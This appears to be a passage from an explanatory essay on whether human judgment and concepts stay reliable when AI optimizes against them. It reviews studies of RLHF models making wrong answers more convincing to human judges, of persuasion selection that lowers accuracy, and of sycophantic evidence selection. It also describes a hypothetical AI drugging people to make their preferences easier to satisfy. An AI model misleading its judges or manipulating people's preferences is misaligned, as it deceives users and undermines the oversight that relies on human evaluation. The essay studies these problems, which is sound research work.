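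If spread evenly, these alterations would change each color value by about 20 out of 255. Random changes of that size don't change people's answers, so researchers had assumed that human vision was stable in this range. Adversarial training had made the network's concept of a dog more like the human one, which also made the network better at finding pictures that people no longer saw as dogs. A more faithful copy of human judgment could similarly help a search find inputs that fool people.

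However, Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label of the original photo. If a search adds clear bird features to a photo of a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable answer.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested judgments of written answers, where mistakes are easier to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model of human ratings. In one task, a language model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes per answer to judge whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

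The table shows how often people approved wrong answers. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct answers barely changed. The model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers about the stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote.

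Consulting more people might not help. Suppose every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each person, independently of the others. At 41%, the rate before training, a majority of 101 people would approve a wrong answer only about 3% of the time. At 65.1%, the rate after training, a majority would approve it more than 99% of the time, so a vote would catch fewer wrong answers than one person would.

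The experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. The language model received so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

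They fixed these problems for the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer raised its reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but hid most of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two experiments.

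This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But people in the original study did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, so the study is still some evidence that optimization can find convincing wrong answers when it can't find right ones, as might happen if no available action can make a plan good.

### Selecting for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested optimization against human judgment more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted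 effect.

For openly available models, this selection moved opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For the leading commercial models of the time, it moved opinions only about 0.6 points further, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

Falsehood itself didn't seem to make replies more persuasive. One model, when told to use invented information, made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Replies with more factual claims were more persuasive, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The search therefore favored replies that appeared to offer evidence, and accuracy suffered as a side effect. Choosing among 12 replies is also a very weak search, at most about 1.6 nats of optimization per reply, so the small effects offer little reassurance about much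 stronger searches.

AI judges can also stand in for people during the search. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates so that an AI judge would prefer them. They then showed 154 people the original and edited pictures in pairs. People chose the originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62–68% of the time. However, most of the gain came from the first edit, before any optimization. Some edits also added landscaping or better furniture, and preferring a hotel with better furniture isn't a mistake if the furniture is really there.

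### When the concept runs out

For some outcomes, people's concepts may not settle what the right answer is, whereas a program that fails its tests is wrong no matter how many people approve it. Elsayed and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with their pictures, because it is hard to say what object an image really shows when it is no longer a picture of a real object. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made to fall on the boundary between categories, such as frog and turtle. People took longer to respond to the more ambiguous ones. More viewing time might not help with such pictures, because there may be nothing more to discover.

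The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2018 essay, *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*, that different definitions of a moral concept can agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones. In everyday life, it rarely matters whether "happiness" means pleasant feelings or satisfaction with one's life, because the two usually go together. But Scandinavian countries do best in surveys of life satisfaction, while Latin American countries do best in surveys of positive feelings. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward distant suburbs, so a person's judgments about ordinary cases don't show which theory they are following.

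Two measures of a good life can be imperfectly correlated and still agree closely under strong optimization. If they jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, the best of a million lives by one measure will usually score nearly as high on the other. The problem is serious when the correlation itself breaks down. For example, people usually feel good when they achieve something, but a machine that stimulated the brain directly could produce the feeling without the achievement. A search for the most pleasant feelings could then lead to lives without achievement, and people disagree about how much would be lost.

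The human concept of happiness may never have favored one of these measures over the other. If so, an AI could extend it toward either pleasant feelings or achievement without misreading it. Even an AI that fully shared the human concept couldn't use it to decide which to pursue.

### Changing the model of the world

Peter de Blanc described a related problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent has a goal that refers to things in its model of the world, then adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things. It has to decide what its goal now means before it can plan. The AI that wanted diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms faced this problem.

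One approach that de Blanc considered is to translate between the models by matching their behavior. Roughly, a state in the new model corresponds to an old state if the same actions lead to similar observations and to states that also correspond. When the match is uncertain, the value of a new state s′ is

U′(s′) = Σ P(s | s′) · U(s),

where P(s | s′) is how strongly s′ matches the old state s. For example, a carbon-14 crystal that matched "diamond" with a weight of 0.7 and "not diamond" with a weight of 0.3 would be worth 0.7 diamonds.

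This gives the agent an answer, but people might not accept it. Two crystals could behave alike in every way the old model recorded and still differ in something people would care about once they knew of it.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, introduced the broader term "model splintering" in 2020 for cases where concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. Suppose a factory has only handled blue eggs and red cubes, and workers call the eggs "bleggs". When a blue cube arrives, they find that their earlier use of the word doesn't determine whether color or shape matters more, because the two had always occurred together.

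Optimization makes splintering more likely because producing some of the features that usually occur together is often easier than producing all of them. If color alone accounts for most of the score for a blegg, an optimizer will paint cubes blue. Armstrong suggested that an AI should try to detect when its concepts are splintering, then act more cautiously or ask people what to do.

### Judgment after reflection

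One reply is that the standard was always what people would conclude if they knew more and thought longer, not their quick judgment. A concept then stays correct if it keeps agreeing with this reflective judgment under optimization, and a picture or argument that fools people only briefly doesn't count against the standard.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Most of Elsayed and colleagues' pictures stopped fooling people who had time to look. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the question creators produced the correct answers by combining the answers of people who had no time limit. The study therefore found that hurried judgment had become a worse guide to careful judgment.

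But longer thought doesn't help much if someone else controls the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even an ideal reasoner will go wrong after trusting an AI that picks examples to agree with the user. Its experiment adapts a classic puzzle in which people guess the rule that generates sets of three numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", but someone guesses "increasing even numbers". About one in eight increasing triples is entirely even, so a person who believes the examples are random will take each all-even triple as favoring the guess by a factor of eight. If an agreeable AI shows three such triples, the odds shift by a factor of 512. Someone who initially thought the guess was 100 times less likely than the real rule would then favor the guess by about five to one.

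The person does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treats the examples as random, and thinking about the same three examples for longer wouldn't reveal the mistake. A definition of reflective judgment therefore has to specify who chooses the evidence. One proposal is debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a person judges the result. Demski notes that debate looks promising if every terrible plan has some objection that people could understand and would accept. Armstrong has suggested that this may be true, but nobody has shown it.

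Reflection can also fail to settle what a concept means, because different ways of reflecting could lead to different answers. Demski imagines people who base their morality on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, then learn that ghosts don't exist. They could keep their rules about honesty and murder and drop only the explanation. They could give up every value they had justified by ghosts and keep simple pleasures. Or they could try to work out which values they would have held anyway. A good enough model could predict which path they would take, but they might not trust that prediction as a guide to what is right.

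A person can recognize a better judge without being able to reproduce their judgments. Someone might trust an excellent psychiatrist to tell how depressed they are, even when they would have guessed differently. Demski suggests that an AI could likewise rely on models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. "Stays correct" would then mean that people have good reason to trust the AI's estimates over their own. This would let the AI correct human mistakes, but a search could also exploit those standards of trust.

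### Staying with outcomes people understand

Another reply is to keep the AI away from outcomes that people judge unreliably or have no definite judgment about. This is part of the appeal of narrow questions, such as whether people are still alive and in familiar circumstances. The concept would then only have to stay correct under any search within a limited set of outcomes, which is much easier than staying correct across everything an AI could bring about.

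It is hard to know where the limit should be. Before Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, researchers had good reason to think that human vision was stable under alterations below a certain size, since random alterations had no effect. A directed search found exceptions. So before relying on a limited set of outcomes, testers would need to search that set for outcomes that people misjudge. Siren worlds are a further problem, because an outcome can look familiar in every part that people inspect but be terrible elsewhere.

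Such a limit would also rule out some good outcomes. Many people today live in ways that their distant ancestors couldn't have understood, and some of the best possible futures may be equally strange to us. The limit could move as people learned more, but then they would need a way to extend their concepts to new cases.

### Extending a concept by choice

People sometimes extend a concept by making a decision rather than by discovering what the word had always meant. In 2006, astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Courts do something similar when they decide how an old law applies to a new technology. If "good outcome" works this way, some extreme cases have no correct answer for an AI to find until people decide whether they count as good.

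"Stays correct" would then partly describe how the AI behaves. The AI would have to recognize that a case was undecided, leave the decision to people and follow what they chose. An AI that filled the universe with what it preferred to count as "happiness" would be at fault for deciding alone, even if people might have made the same choice.

Relying on human judgment requires an account of which choices are legitimate. *Embedded Agency* describes a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An AI that had to satisfy human preferences could make its task much easier by giving people this drug, and they would then sincerely choose to keep taking it. Most of us would say that this choice doesn't count, because the AI caused it to make people easier to satisfy. But every way of presenting a question influences the answer somewhat, so designers would also need a concept of undue influence.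 A search could then find undue influence that the concept doesn't cover.
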